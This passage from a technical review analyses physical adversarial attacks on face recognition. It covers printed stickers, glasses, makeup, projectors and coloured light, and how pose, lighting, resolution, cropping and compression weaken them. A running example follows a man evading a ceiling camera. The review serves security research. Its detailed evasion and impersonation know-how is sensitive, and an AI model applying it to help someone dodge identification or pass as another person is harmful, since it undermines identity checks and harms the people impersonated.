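In *ADVHAT*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) tested stickers in head poses that they had not optimised for. Each sticker was a printed colour rectangle on the front of a knitted hat, just above the eyes, meant to stop ArcFace from recognising the wearer (dodging). During optimisation, they bent the image of the rectangle into a parabolic curve, tilted it back and pasted it onto a photo of the wearer facing the camera. They varied the bend, tilt and position slightly, but used no photos of a turned head.

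The first test used ten people aged 5 to 36, all facing the camera in even light. With the hat alone, the system recognised the wearers fairly well. Adding the sticker lowered the similarity score by more than 0.5 in most cases, and only one person's final score was above 0.2. Scores fell least for two children under 10, whose scores with the hat alone were already lower. Like Zheng and colleagues, Komkov and Petiushko report scores rather than success rates. They quote ArcFace thresholds from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches the operator will accept.

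Four of the ten people posed for 11 more pairs of photos with their original stickers. In eight pairs, they leaned their heads forward or back while turning them left or right, and in the other three, the lighting changed. Each pair had one photo of the person wearing the hat without the sticker and one with it, so every condition has a benign control, which FaceAdv lacks.

Scores with the sticker were higher than in the first test, but the attack still worked. When the wearers leaned their heads forward, the scores stayed below 0.2, and they rose gradually as the head came up. The researchers connect this to how much of the sticker the camera could see. If a sticker slopes back by 20 degrees, lowering the head by 20 degrees makes it face a level camera directly, while raising the head by 30 degrees cuts its apparent height to about 68% of what it is when the head is level. They believe the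 attack survives any rotation that keeps the sticker visible, though they call the test set "crucially small". The paper doesn't give the poses in degrees, so we can't tell how far the wearers turned.

Some parts of an adversarial pattern matter more than others, so visible area alone does not fully predict its effect. Kaznacheev and colleagues trimmed their forehead patch from different sides and remeasured the similarity score. Removing the lower edge, near the eyebrows, almost eliminated the effect, while trimming the top made little difference. Komkov and Petiushko had similarly found that optimising their sticker's height always moved it down towards the eyes. Raising the chin first hides the top of the forehead, where the skin curves away, so a forehead patch may lose some visible area before it loses the lower strip that matters most.

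### Fifteen degrees of yaw and pitch in simulation

It is hard to change only a volunteer's head pose and keep everything else constant, so Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) used computer models of faces in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*. They fitted a 3D face to each of 200 near-frontal photos, put an adversarial pattern shaped like a pair of glasses on its surface and rendered the result from different angles. One series varied yaw and another varied pitch, each from −15 to 15 degrees with 30 images per face. A third series changed only the light, and a mixed series varied all three in 108 images per face. Most of the attacks were impersonations.

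The baseline was a standard gradient method that tunes the pattern without sampling any changes of view. In a white-box attack on ArcFace, the baseline glasses succeeded on 95% of the images with changed light, 90% with changed yaw, 76% with changed pitch and 48% with all three changes. Against CosFace, the figures were 96%, 84%, 61% and 31%. Each figure is an average over the whole range, so success at the far end was probably lower. If success against ArcFace fell linearly with pitch from 95% for a level face, and averaged 76%, it would be about 56% at 15 degrees.

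Face3DAdv, the method the paper proposes, renders the 3D face at many angles during the optimisation, which raised attack success under pitch to 94% against ArcFace and 87% against CosFace. When yaw and pitch were varied together against ArcFace, the earlier patches were strong at some angles and weak at others, while the Face3DAdv patch was more even. Pitch still reduced its success more than yaw did.

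Foreshortening can't explain much of this. A flat patch that faces forwards keeps 97% of its height at a pitch of 15 degrees, and a yaw of 15 degrees takes just as much off its width. Nor does the reason seem to lie in where the pattern sits. Yang and colleagues also simulated the hat sticker and a patterned face mask, both tuned with the earlier hat method. Against CosFace, the hat succeeded on 85% of images with yaw and 63% with pitch, and the mask on 95% and 75%. Glasses, hat and mask therefore all did 20 to 23 points worse under pitch, although they cover different parts of the face. (The averages combine raised and lowered heads, so they could hide a difference between the two.)

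When the researchers tuned the baseline glasses on CosFace and tried them on ArcFace, dodging succeeded on 27% of the images with yaw, 45% with pitch and 68% in the mixed series. Dodging worked best in the conditions that reduced impersonation most. Pitch may make a face harder to match to anyone, with or without the glasses, but the study has no results for bare faces at each angle to confirm this.

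Five volunteers then wore 3D-printed glasses and reproduced the poses for a camera, all trying to pass as the same person. With Face3DAdv, the success rate against CosFace was 65% under pitch, 69% under yaw and 72% under changed light, compared with 87%, 98% and 99% in simulation. The order was the same, but the gap between pitch and yaw was smaller, and with only five volunteers that gap could easily be noise.

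### Whether the attacker should face the camera

Attacks seem likely to work best from the front, since most crafting images are frontal. *AdvScene* supports this for object detectors. It tuned each patch on a single view, placed it in a 3D reconstruction of the scene and moved the virtual camera. Success was highest near the view used for crafting and dropped sharply as the viewing geometry changed.

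The face studies suggest that impersonation works best in a pose that the attacker prepared for and that shows the important part of the pattern. For symmetrical stickers or glasses, this usually means facing the camera. FaceAdv's stickers for ArcFace were on one side, and the crafting images included turned heads, so a frontal view had no special advantage. Dodging is different because a turned head can lower the genuine score by itself. The hat sticker worked well with the head leaning forward, even though Komkov and Petiushko had tuned it only from the front. More of the sticker was visible in that pose, but the hat may also have hidden more of the face.

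Head pose also seems to weaken adversarial patterns in near-infrared images. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) optimises a pattern's shape and position rather than its colour. On video of people moving their heads, this attack fooled the system in more frames than the two methods it was compared with, except where the pose severely distorted the pattern or nearly hid it.

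Another approach is to spread the change over the whole face, so some of it is visible from any direction. An, Yao and colleagues note in *ImU* that earlier adversarial glasses were tuned on almost frontal photos. They printed such glasses for one attacker, who failed to pass as the target in any of the poses shown. They then used an image generator to find a make-up style that worked across photos of the attacker in several poses, and a cosmetology student applied it. The system accepted the attacker as the target in all four photos shown, with confidence between 0.83 and 0.99. This is a single demonstration, and the make-up differs from the glasses in more than its coverage. The researchers had a practical reason to try this approach, because some recognition systems ask for several photos in different poses before they accept anyone.

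The ceiling camera may be less of a problem for the man in the corridor than it sounds. If his forehead slopes back by 15 degrees, the sticker faces 15 degrees above the horizontal. A camera 30 degrees above him is then 15 degrees off the sticker's axis, the same as a level camera, so the sticker appears equally tall in both views. However, the distance from his eyes to his mouth appears to shrink to roughly 87%, which makes the sticker too tall for the face beneath it. None of his four crafting photos had those proportions.

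### Angles that face studies have barely tested

At 3.3 metres from the camera, the man reaches a pitch of 20 degrees, the limit of the FaceAdv test. None of these face studies reports a success rate for the steeper angles he reaches as he comes closer. Yang and colleagues stopped at 15 degrees, and Zheng and colleagues moved their camera by only 5 degrees sideways and 2 degrees vertically. A person passing under a ceiling camera while looking into a shop window has a large yaw and a large pitch at once. Only Yang and colleagues report a success rate for yaw and pitch combined, and they used simulated faces with at most 15 degrees of each.

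More recent studies have photographed a wider range of head poses but pooled the results. Kaznacheev and colleagues had their ten participants walk towards the camera while moving their heads within a 15-degree range, but gave one misidentification rate for all the frames. Borsukiewicz and colleagues photographed their 20 painted volunteers from the front, in left and right profile, and with the chin up and down. Their main results combine all five poses, so a pattern that failed only in profile could have the same average as one that was slightly weaker in every pose.

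The nearest evidence for steep views comes from pedestrian detectors. *AdvSerial* (2026) simulated people wearing adversarial patterns and moved a virtual camera over them in an arc with a 10-metre radius. Most of the attacks it compared lost much of their effect beyond 60 degrees. The paper's own pattern, whose most important parts were on the torso, fell to about 57% success between 80 and 90 degrees because the head and upper body hid those parts. Two patterns with a uniform texture stayed above roughly 75% in that range because they were still visible on the shoulders.

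The blocking would work in much the same way on a face, where the brow hides the eyes from above and the nose hides the far cheek from the side. The success rates probably don't carry over, because a pedestrian detector can find a person from the top of a head, while a face recognition system needs to see the face. At 80 degrees from above, it might fail to recognise the man even without his sticker.

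## Lighting and colour

The corridor's ceiling lights will light the man's face from above, and they may be dimmer or yellower than the light in his four crafting photos. How much this weakens an adversarial pattern depends largely on how he put it on his face, because a sticker only reflects the light already there, while a projector adds its own.

### From lamp to pixel value

Reflectance is the share of incoming light that a surface sends back. Pale skin might reflect 40% of red light and a dark ink 10%. The camera's sensor receives the product of reflectance and illumination, and the camera then turns this signal into a stored number. For one colour channel, the steps come to roughly

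pixel value = g(w × (t × ρ × E + n)),

where ρ is the reflectance, E the illumination, t the exposure, n the sensor noise, w the white-balance factor and g the tone curve.

When the illumination E falls, automatic exposure lengthens the exposure time t. Their product stays roughly constant, so the camera records skin and ink at nearly the same values as before. Even with a fixed exposure, the skin reflects four times as much red light as the ink, because a drop in E reduces both by the same factor.

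Noise limits how far a camera can make up for dim light. The number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly by about its square root, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Many cameras smooth noisy pictures, which removes the fine parts of an adversarial pattern first. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anyone who is walking.

White balance corrects for the tint of the light. If a lamp gives off half as much blue as red, the camera doubles the blue channel, including its noise. A single correction for the whole picture can't suit both sides of a face if a window lights one cheek and a lamp lights the other. It also can't fully correct printed colours, because two inks that match in daylight may reflect different wavelengths and look different under an LED.

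The tone curve compresses the signal into 256 levels. A typical curve raises the signal to the power 1/2.2, which gives dark tones more of the levels. If the skin in the example is stored at 180, the ink is stored at 96. If the light drops to a quarter and the exposure stays the same, these values fall to 96 and 51. The skin still reflects four times as much light as the ink, but the difference between their stored values shrinks from 84 levels to 45.

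### A printed sticker under three light levels

Zheng and colleagues tested their stickers on ten people in a windowless room, with a ring light in front of the wearer. A cross-shaped rail moved the camera through the same few degrees for every video. For each sticker, the researchers filmed the wearer with a neutral expression in dim, normal and bright light, then with three other expressions in normal light. They took about 35 frames from each of the six videos and repeated the recordings without a sticker. The evaluation used 5,880 images, while Komkov and Petiushko's test of the hat sticker used 128.

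The researchers compared two versions of the sticker at each light level. They tuned the basic version for a neutral face in normal light. They tuned the improved version on all four expressions and randomly changed the contrast and brightness during the optimisation. The table gives the lowest and highest similarity scores across the three light levels, all with a neutral expression.

| Wearer and goal | No sticker | Basic sticker | Improved sticker |
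|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 4, dodging | 0.81–0.83 | 0.48–0.50 | 0.36–0.38 |
| Volunteer 7, dodging | 0.92–0.96 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.29–0.38 |
| Volunteer 9, dodging | 0.90–0.93 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.43–0.48 |
| Volunteer 7 as volunteer 8 | 0.20–0.22 | 0.36–0.37 | 0.37–0.40 |
| Volunteer 8 as volunteer 9 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.33–0.37 | 0.37–0.42 |
| Volunteer 9 as volunteer 10 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.32–0.37 | 0.40–0.41 |

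With the basic sticker, no dodging score varied by more than 0.07 between light levels, whereas volunteer 4's scores for neutral and sad faces differed by 0.21. Volunteer 9's sticker lost the most effect, lowering the score by 0.43 in normal light but by 0.35 at one of the other two levels. Volunteer 7's sticker worked slightly better outside the normal light used to tune it. At an illustrative threshold of 0.40, volunteer 7 would have evaded recognition in dim and bright light but not in normal light.

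The improved sticker gave better scores in every row, which Zheng and colleagues take as evidence that modelling light and expression makes a sticker more robust. But modelling light probably contributed little. If it had produced the improvement, most of the gain should have appeared at the two unfamiliar light levels, since the basic sticker should already have been at its best in normal light. The improved sticker lowered the three dodging scores by a further 0.07 on average in normal light, and by between 0.08 and 0.09 at the other two levels. Impersonation scores rose by about 0.05 in normal light and slightly less at the other levels. The improvement may have come from tuning the sticker on four photos rather than one.

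The small effect of brightness matches the formula's prediction for a printed pattern, at least until noise dominates. In dim light, Shen and colleagues' stickers became less effective at dodging ArcFace, but not the other two models. However, Zheng and colleagues varied only the strength of their lamp, which always shone from the front. A ceiling light would brighten the man's forehead and shade his eye sockets. The sticker would keep its contrast, but the shading on his face would differ from that in all four photos used to craft the sticker, and the gradient depends on the whole face.

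### Colours that change in print

A sticker's colours can be wrong even in the light the attacker planned for. Zheng and colleagues trained a small network to predict printed colours, using a palette of 512 colours photographed in normal light. During optimisation, the software passed every trial sticker through this network before pasting it onto the face, so gradient descent worked with colours the camera was likely to record.

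In a trial with three people, leaving out the map reduced the sticker's effect, measured from each person's bare-face score, by 4% to 11%. This loss is modest, but the trial covered only one light level.

The map also left much of the colour error uncorrected. Its typical (root-mean-square) error was about 2.5 levels out of 255 on the palette, but about 20 on an actual sticker, compared with 30 for the uncorrected file. The palette consisted of large plain squares, while a sticker has fine detail, so spreading ink and camera blur probably mixed neighbouring colours, which a colour-by-colour map can't predict. Slight misalignment between the two images would also add to the measured error.

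The researchers fitted the map under normal light, so it too is tuned to the conditions in which the attack was crafted. Under a yellower lamp, the camera would record different colours from the ones the network predicts, unless white balance cancelled the difference. The tests at three light levels don't address this because, as far as the study reports, only the lamp's strength changed.

Printing appears far more damaging in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025), which tested patches made to hide a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant from two object detectors. Without a patch, the detectors' average confidence that each object was present was 0.97. It fell to 0.66 when the researchers pasted the patches into the photographs digitally, but only to 0.90 when they printed the patches and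 stuck them on the objects. The printed patches kept less than a quarter of the digital effect, even though the researchers used a roughly $35,000 industrial printer and the same camera throughout.

Biton and colleagues attribute the lost confidence to colour error and to noise in the scene. As evidence of colour error, they report that 99% of pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the printed ones. But this counts even a one-level change, and 78% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. The largest change in any one pixel is more informative. It averaged 221 levels between the digital patches and the photographed prints and 75 between the repeated photographs, though a small misalignment at a sharp edge could also produce a large value. Printing clearly altered the patches more than noise alone would, but the experiment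 doesn't show how much of the lost confidence was due to each cause.

The two studies measured different losses, so the much smaller loss in the face study doesn't show that face recognition tolerates wrong colours better. Zheng and colleagues compared two printed stickers, one of which was designed with the printer and camera in mind. Biton and colleagues compared a printed patch with a digital one that was never printed or rephotographed, so their comparison includes every loss from printing and rephotographing, not just the losses that better colours can recover.

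### Light added by a projector

A projected pattern follows a different rule from a printed one. The skin reflects both the light of the room, A, and the light of the pattern, P, so the sensor receives ρ × (A + P) where the pattern shines and ρ × A where it doesn't. The contrast between the two areas is

(A + P) / A.

Suppose a projector puts 200 lux (lumens per square metre) on the bright parts of the pattern. In a room with 100 lux of ambient light, the contrast between the bright and dark parts is 300 to 100, or 3:1. With 1,000 lux of ambient light, it is 1,200 to 1,000, or 1.2:1. A longer exposure can't restore the contrast, because it brightens both parts by the same factor. To get back to 3:1, the attacker would need a projector ten times as bright.

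This loss remains after the camera applies its tone curve. If the camera stores skin that the pattern leaves unlit at 100, it stores the brightest parts of the pattern at 165 in the dim room and 109 in the bright one, so the difference falls from 65 levels to 9. If the pattern's effect on the similarity score shrank in proportion, an impersonation that gained 0.35 in the dim room would gain about 0.05 in the bright one. A printed sticker would keep its full contrast in both rooms.

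*Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* tested the method on 50 people in a room with fixed lighting. The attacker first projected sample colours onto a white background, photographed them and fitted a correction from the colours in the file to those in the photo. The software then aligned the pattern with landmarks on the attacker's face. Each person moved their head naturally for about 30 seconds under the projection.

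When 25 people used the attack to impersonate the actor Rowan Atkinson, it succeeded 23 times against FaceNet, 21 times against SphereFace (another public recognition model) and 15 times against a commercial system. Ten other people tried dodging, which worked every time against the two public models and seven times against the commercial one. The threshold was strict, at one false match in 10,000 comparisons. But an impersonation counted as a success if any frame of the half-minute video passed, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a single photo would pass.

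The researchers attribute some of the failures to strong ambient or directional light, which overpowered the projection. They did not measure success at different light levels. Other attempts failed because the projector was out of focus or because the pattern covered so much of the face that the detector missed it.

The colour correction assumes that the recorded colour of two lights together is the sum of their recorded colours. This is true of the sensor's signal but not of the file after the tone curve is applied. With a tone curve with exponent 1/2.2, light that would be stored as 50 in a dark room raises skin already stored at 100 to only about 109, not 150. The white background also introduces error, because skin reflects less light than white paper and absorbs more of the blue.

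### Portable projectors

Small projectors degrade the projected pattern further. In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a projector whose real resolution was below that of its input and whose output barely changed at the ends of the brightness range. The camera also recorded moiré, bands that appear when the pixels or refresh rate of the projected image interfere with the sensor. They therefore kept the pattern within the range where the projector's output was roughly proportional to its input, added artificial moiré during the optimisation and made the pattern grey. They also varied the pattern's brightness by up to 30% at each optimisation step.

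In one experiment, researchers projected patterns onto five people and five artificial heads or masks to make each pass as a chosen person. The average similarity score was 14% lower after projection than in the digital version of the attack. When the pattern was tuned and tested on the same model, the average score for real faces fell from 0.77 to 0.67 for ArcFace, from 0.72 to 0.52 for MobileFace and from 0.88 to 0.68 for FaceNet.

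Averaged over every pairing of crafting and target model, the five people's scores fell by about 15% with grey patterns and 20% with coloured ones. Using only grey restricts the design of the pattern, but the projector makes fewer colour errors. On a plastic head, the colour-related measures raised the physical ArcFace score from 0.69 to 0.74, while the digital score hardly changed. That test used a single head and a single target, so it is only weak evidence of how much the measures help.

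Nearly all the projections succeeded despite the lower scores, because the scores had started far above the thresholds of 0.28 for ArcFace, 0.21 for MobileFace and 0.43 for FaceNet. Jiang and colleagues took these thresholds from earlier work, where they were chosen to maximise accuracy on a standard set of photos, and a bank might well set stricter ones. They also kept the best of three photos for each projection. Above all, they ran every test in an office with fixed lighting, so the 14% drop reflects the effect of projecting and photographing a pattern, but not of changes in the room's light.

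Biton and colleagues varied the ambient light, though with a patch projected onto a model car. At 100, 200 and 400 lux, the patch lowered a detector's confidence by a median of 12.7%, 10.6% and 8.9%. They conclude that the method is robust to lighting because these differences were not statistically significant. But their system learns a pattern by projecting it, photographing the result and adjusting it, and they ran this process at each light level. The test therefore shows that an attacker can learn a pattern at any of the three levels, but it doesn't show whether a pattern learned at 100 lux would still work at 400 lux.

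The other results fit the formula for added light. The strongest of three projectors (6,000 lumens) lowered confidence by a median of 30%, and the weakest (1,800 lumens) by 7%. In a separate test on coloured cups, the attack removed all of the detector's confidence on white, light grey and yellow cups but less than half of it on orange and blue ones. A blue cup absorbs most of the red light in a pattern, so the projector can produce fewer colours on it. Skin should restrict the colours similarly, but much less. Darker skin gives the sensor a weaker and noisier signal, but it doesn't by itself reduce the ratio between lit and unlit areas, because it also reflects less of the room's light.

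*ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes the sum of projected and natural light in its optimisation. The *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025) describes a calculation using whole spectra instead of three colour channels. It adds the spectrum of each projector pixel to that of sunlight, multiplies the sum by the reflectance of skin at each wavelength and converts the result to red, green and blue. This can represent colour changes that a single factor per channel would miss.

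To imitate the camera, the researchers also trained a neural network on 2,270 pairs of images from a camera simulator, with adjustable settings for contrast, saturation, tone curve, colour correction and two kinds of noise filtering. This lets gradient descent account for how the camera's processing alters a pixel change. The projected pattern also contains eyebrows, eyes and a nose, which the attacker lines up with their own. In 50 physical tests, Liu and colleagues found alignment errors negligible.

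The optical model used to craft the attack still assumes the reflectance of Asian skin and the spectrum of sunlight, so its predicted colours would be less accurate for a person with different skin or in a room lit by LEDs. Wei and colleagues credit ProjAttacker with reducing the loss between design and capture, but note that the field lacks standard benchmarks under varied ambient light.

### Lighting as the attack

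In all these experiments, the attacker designs a pattern, and the room's light may weaken it. Lighting can also be the perturbation itself. Wei and colleagues describe an attack called ARA, which searches for lighting that makes a recognition model fail while the face still looks naturally lit. One version improves the lighting step by step using feedback from the recognition system, and another uses a neural network to predict suitable settings in one step. Its developers checked the results on real faces lit by precisely controlled lamps.

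A relighting attack does not depend on small coloured shapes, which a printer can reproduce inaccurately and resizing can erase. However, the attacker must control the light that reaches the face. Lamps in a dark room give nearly full control, but daylight from a window would weaken the effect, as it does with a projected pattern. The man in the corridor cannot control the ceiling lights, so relighting is of little use to him.

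Coloured light can also fool the check that a face is real, which normally rejects printed photos before the system compares identities. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) held a printed portrait of the victim in front of a camera and lit it with a coloured lamp. They searched for a colour that made the check accept the portrait, using only its yes-or-no outputs, and varied brightness, tone curve and glare during the search so that the colour would still work when photographed. The physical attack fooled the check more than 96% of the time and the complete system 88% of the time. The identity comparison worked correctly, since the portrait showed the victim.

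Some recognition systems measure a face's shape by projecting a known pattern of light and calculating depth from how the face distorts it. Wei and colleagues describe attacks that alter this pattern or project interfering light over it, which corrupts the 3D measurement before the system compares faces. Here too, the camera receives the sum of the two light sources, so the interference must be strong enough to be detectable against the system's own light.

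Attacks that relight the face need a different control from sticker attacks. The light is itself the perturbation, so there can be no unperturbed image of the face in the same light. Comparing the relit face with the face in ordinary light measures the attack's total effect, but an unusual colour or a deep shadow might cause errors without any optimisation. A comparison with randomly chosen lighting of similar strength would show how much the optimisation added.

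In a small student project, *Adversarial Attack on Facial Recognition using Visible Light*, Frearson and Nguyen (2020) fitted infrared LEDs to the brim of a hat and photographed one wearer with the lights in arbitrary positions. When the LEDs were on, a face detector's confidence fell by about 25%, but a recognition system's confidence in the wearer's identity rose by about 15% in the same photo. They had to run the test in low light because the laptop camera's infrared filter blocked the LEDs' light in a brighter room.

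## Resolution, compression and face cropping

The corridor camera also records the man's face with fewer pixels than his desk camera did. If a camera's picture is W pixels wide and covers a horizontal angle α, an object of width w at distance d spans

W × w / (2 × d × tan(α/2))

pixels. With a picture 1,280 pixels wide and a 60-degree angle, a face 16 centimetres wide spans about 355 pixels at 0.5 metres, 59 at 3 metres and 35 at 5 metres. The software may also compress the picture before it crops and resizes the face.

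### Sampling and blur

Each camera pixel stores one average value for a small square of the scene. Recording a repeating pattern requires at least two pixels per repeat, one for the light half and one for the dark. At 5 metres a pixel covers about 4.5 millimetres of the man's face, so the picture loses any pattern that repeats more often than about every 9 millimetres. At 0.5 metres the limit is 0.9 millimetres, but the recognition model never receives detail that fine because its input is a 112-pixel crop. If the face fills the crop, each pixel covers 1.4 millimetres and the limit is 2.9 millimetres.

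At about 1.6 metres, the camera and the crop limit detail equally. Closer than that, the resize discards the extra detail the camera recorded, so the sticker should lose very little detail as the distance grows from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. Between 1.6 and 5 metres, the finest pattern that survives becomes about three times as coarse.

Patterns near the limit lose some contrast because each pixel averages the light that falls on it. A pattern that repeats every two pixels keeps at most 64% of its contrast, and one that repeats every four pixels keeps 90%. Detail finer than the limit can appear as a false, coarser pattern. If the sticker has stripes every 6 millimetres and the camera samples every 4.5, the picture shows faint stripes 18 millimetres apart. The attacker never computed those stripes, so there is no reason to expect them to help the attack.

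Blur removes more. A slightly defocused lens acts roughly like a Gaussian blur, which multiplies the contrast of a wave repeating every p pixels by exp(−2π²σ²/p²), where σ is the blur's width in pixels. With σ = 1, a wave that repeats every 4 pixels keeps 29% of its contrast, and one that repeats every 20 keeps 95%. Movement blurs the image only along the direction of travel. Someone crossing the view at 1.4 metres a second moves 28 millimetres during an exposure of 1/50 second. This erases vertical stripes 28 millimetres apart, and finer stripes keep at most about a fifth of their contrast. The man is walking towards the camera, so his sticker smears less.

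The face itself tolerates lower resolution much better than the perturbation does. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* found that shrinking portraits to 112 pixels barely changed their embeddings. For most of the recognition models, the cosine similarity between the original and shrunken portraits' embeddings was above 0.99.

### Attacks at a distance

Shen and colleagues' face stickers dodged ArcFace less than half as often at 70 centimetres as at 30. Lower resolution is unlikely to be the cause, because the camera in the example above would still give the face 253 pixels at 70 centimetres, and a camera with half the resolution would give it 127. Perspective may have contributed, since a nose tip 25 millimetres in front of the eyes looks about 9% larger relative to them at 30 centimetres and 4% larger at 70. There were also few trials, with probably seven successes in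 eight at 30 centimetres and three in eight at 70.

Kaznacheev and colleagues filmed people walking towards the camera but pooled the frames, so their results are not separated by distance. The closest evidence for distances of several metres comes from Bagley and colleagues, who tested patches against person detectors. These patches generally weakened with distance and needed about 1,000 regions of uniform colour to have much effect.

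If the man's sticker is 13 centimetres wide and 5 high, it covers about 1,000 camera pixels at 2.8 metres and about 320 at 5 metres. A recognition model might need fewer distinct regions than a person detector does, so the figure of 1,000 may not apply to it. But the sticker cannot show more regions in the image than the pixels it covers.

### How a new crop weakens a perturbation

Face detectors differ in how much forehead, chin and background they include in the box. Suppose an attacker alters a photo using a detector whose box is 600 pixels wide, and the target system's detector draws one 690 pixels wide around the same centre. Both systems shrink the box to 112 pixels. A spot 250 pixels from the centre in the original photo lands 47 pixels from the centre of the attacker's crop but 41 from the centre of the target system's, and a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels in the attacker's crop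 repeats every 3.5 in the target system's.

When a face is cropped differently, an eyebrow and the perturbation on it move together because both are part of the photo. As in Luo and colleagues' cropping test, the model can still recognise what has moved, but the attacker tuned the perturbation only for its original position and size.

Croft and colleagues measured the loss of effectiveness on 3,000 portraits, ten of each of 300 people, from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photos at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They tried seven face detectors with one resizing method, then four resizing methods with one detector, and ran three dodging attacks with each of the 11 combinations. They used the altered photos as the gallery and an unaltered photo of each person as the probe. Every attack was both crafted and tested on ArcFace, so the losses do not include the effect of attacking a different model.

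The cloaking tool LowKey includes a blurred copy of the photo in its optimisation. MIM follows the gradient with momentum, which keeps each step close to the direction of earlier steps. TIP-IM also pulls the embedding towards other people's faces, and it randomly rotates and shifts the image during optimisation. LowKey and MIM could change each pixel by up to 8 levels, and TIP-IM by up to 12.

The table gives LowKey's success rates in per cent. Each row is a detector the attacker used, and each column is one the recognition system used.

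| Attacker's detector | MTCNN | OpenCV | Dlib | MediaPipe | YOLOv8 | Centerface | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100 | 66 | 96 | 95 | 98 | 94 | 99 |
| OpenCV | 94 | 100 | 97 | 95 | 90 | 92 | 92 |
| Dlib | 53 | 23 | 100 | 96 | 47 | 83 | 48 |
| MediaPipe | 57 | 22 | 99 | 100 | 53 | 85 | 54 |
| YOLOv8 | 100 | 67 | 95 | 96 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Centerface | 58 | 22 | 80 | 84 | 51 | 100 | 53 |
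| RetinaFace | 100 | 64 | 95 | 96 | 100 | 93 | 100 |

When the attacker and the system used the same face detector, LowKey always succeeded. Its success rate fell furthest, to 22%, when the attacker used MediaPipe or Centerface and the system used OpenCV. In their worst pairings, MIM succeeded 31% of the time and TIP-IM 51%. TIP-IM probably benefited from its random rotations and shifts, but also from its larger pixel changes.

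LowKey succeeded 22% of the time when the attacker used MediaPipe and the system used OpenCV, but 95% of the time when the detectors were swapped. The perturbations lost similar amounts of strength in both cases. With matching detectors, each lowered the score between a photo and its altered copy by 1.60, from 1 to −0.60. With mismatched detectors, the drops were 0.33 and 0.42, or about 21% and 26% of the original effect.

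The decision thresholds probably explain most of the gap in success. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each way of preparing the images, to keep false matches at 5%. If one detector's crops make different people look more alike to the system, it needs a higher threshold, and more genuine matches fall below it. The study does not report a miss rate for unaltered photos, so some of the 95% may be people whom the system would have missed anyway.

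A perturbation can also lose much of its effect and still succeed. MTCNN, YOLOv8 and RetinaFace draw similar boxes around faces, and LowKey succeeded at least 98% of the time when the detector was switched from any one of them to another. Yet switching from MTCNN to YOLOv8 removed nearly 40% of the perturbation's effect on the score against the same photo. Switching from MTCNN to Dlib removed about 72%, but 96% of the altered photos still evaded the system.

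The overlap between two boxes predicts the loss only weakly, accounting for about 15% of its variation for perturbations crafted with Centerface. Croft and colleagues also mapped which parts of a sample face influenced ArcFace most, and the map changed with the crop. This is consistent with the explanation that the gradient changes, because a new crop can alter which features the model relies on as well as where they fall.

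Even a matching detector can draw a different box, because the perturbation changes its input. The main tests avoided this by using the box from the original photo. When the researchers ran MTCNN again on the altered photos, the new boxes overlapped the old ones by about 93% or 94%, equivalent to a sideways shift of 3% or 4% of the box's width. LowKey's score against the same photo rose from −0.58 to −0.30, so this small change reduced its effect by about 18%.

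These losses may be larger than they would be in a system that aligns faces by landmarks. Croft and colleagues used photos from an aligned dataset and left the alignment step out of their tests. Alignment would cancel much of the difference between two boxes, but some would remain because two detectors may not place the corner of an eye on the same pixel.

### Resizing methods and a remedy for cropping

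The choice of resizing method made little difference. Area resizing averages all the photo pixels inside each output pixel, while bilinear and bicubic resizing take weighted averages of nearby pixels. When Croft and colleagues crafted LowKey with one of these three methods and tested it with another, the score against the same photo stayed between −0.54 and −0.59. Where a method allowed it, they used smoothing to prevent false patterns, which makes the methods' results more alike. Software that resizes without smoothing may skip most of the photo's pixels, so it could produce larger differences.

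Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one photo pixel for each output pixel and ignores the rest. MIM failed when the attacker used this method to craft the perturbation. The altered photo scored 0.99 against the original when the system resized with any of the other three methods, and 0.87 when it also used nearest-neighbour. The gradient reaches only the pixels that the resize copies, so MIM leaves the others unchanged, and any averaging then dilutes the perturbation almost to nothing. Dilution can't explain why MIM also failed when the system used nearest-neighbour. LowKey and TIP-IM avoided this failure, perhaps because they blur or rotate the photo during optimisation, which spreads the gradient to neighbouring pixels.

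To counter the effect of cropping, Croft and colleagues averaged the loss over nine versions of the photo at each optimisation step. Five were cropped using randomly chosen detectors. The other four were randomly rescaled to between half and double size, then resized with a randomly chosen method. Compared with attacks crafted with MTCNN, this raised success against a system using OpenCV from 66% to 90% for LowKey, from 69% to 89% for MIM and from 84% to 90% for TIP-IM.

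The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 27%, but the largest rise in success rate in the results is 24 points, for LowKey. The remedy also weakened LowKey when the detectors matched. Its score against the same photo rose from −0.58 to −0.17, although every altered photo still evaded the system.

The random crops came from the same software library as the seven detectors in the test, so many of the optimisation steps probably used the target's detector. The result therefore shows that an attacker can prepare for several known detectors at once, but it is weaker evidence about a commercial detector the attacker has never used.

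### JPEG compression

JPEG separates brightness from colour and often stores the colour at half the resolution. It divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, which range from uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. This rounding, called quantisation, causes most of the loss. The steps are larger for fine patterns because people notice them less.

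At quality 50 on the usual scale of 1 to 100, the standard step for brightness is 11 for the coarsest horizontal wave and 99 for the finest diagonal one. Suppose a perturbation adds 20 to each wave. If the coarse wave rises from 33 to 53, JPEG stores 3 for the original and 5 for the altered version, and the decoder multiplies these by 11 to get 33 and 55. The perturbation has grown from 20 to 22. If the fine wave rises from 10 to 30, JPEG stores 0 both times, and the perturbation disappears.

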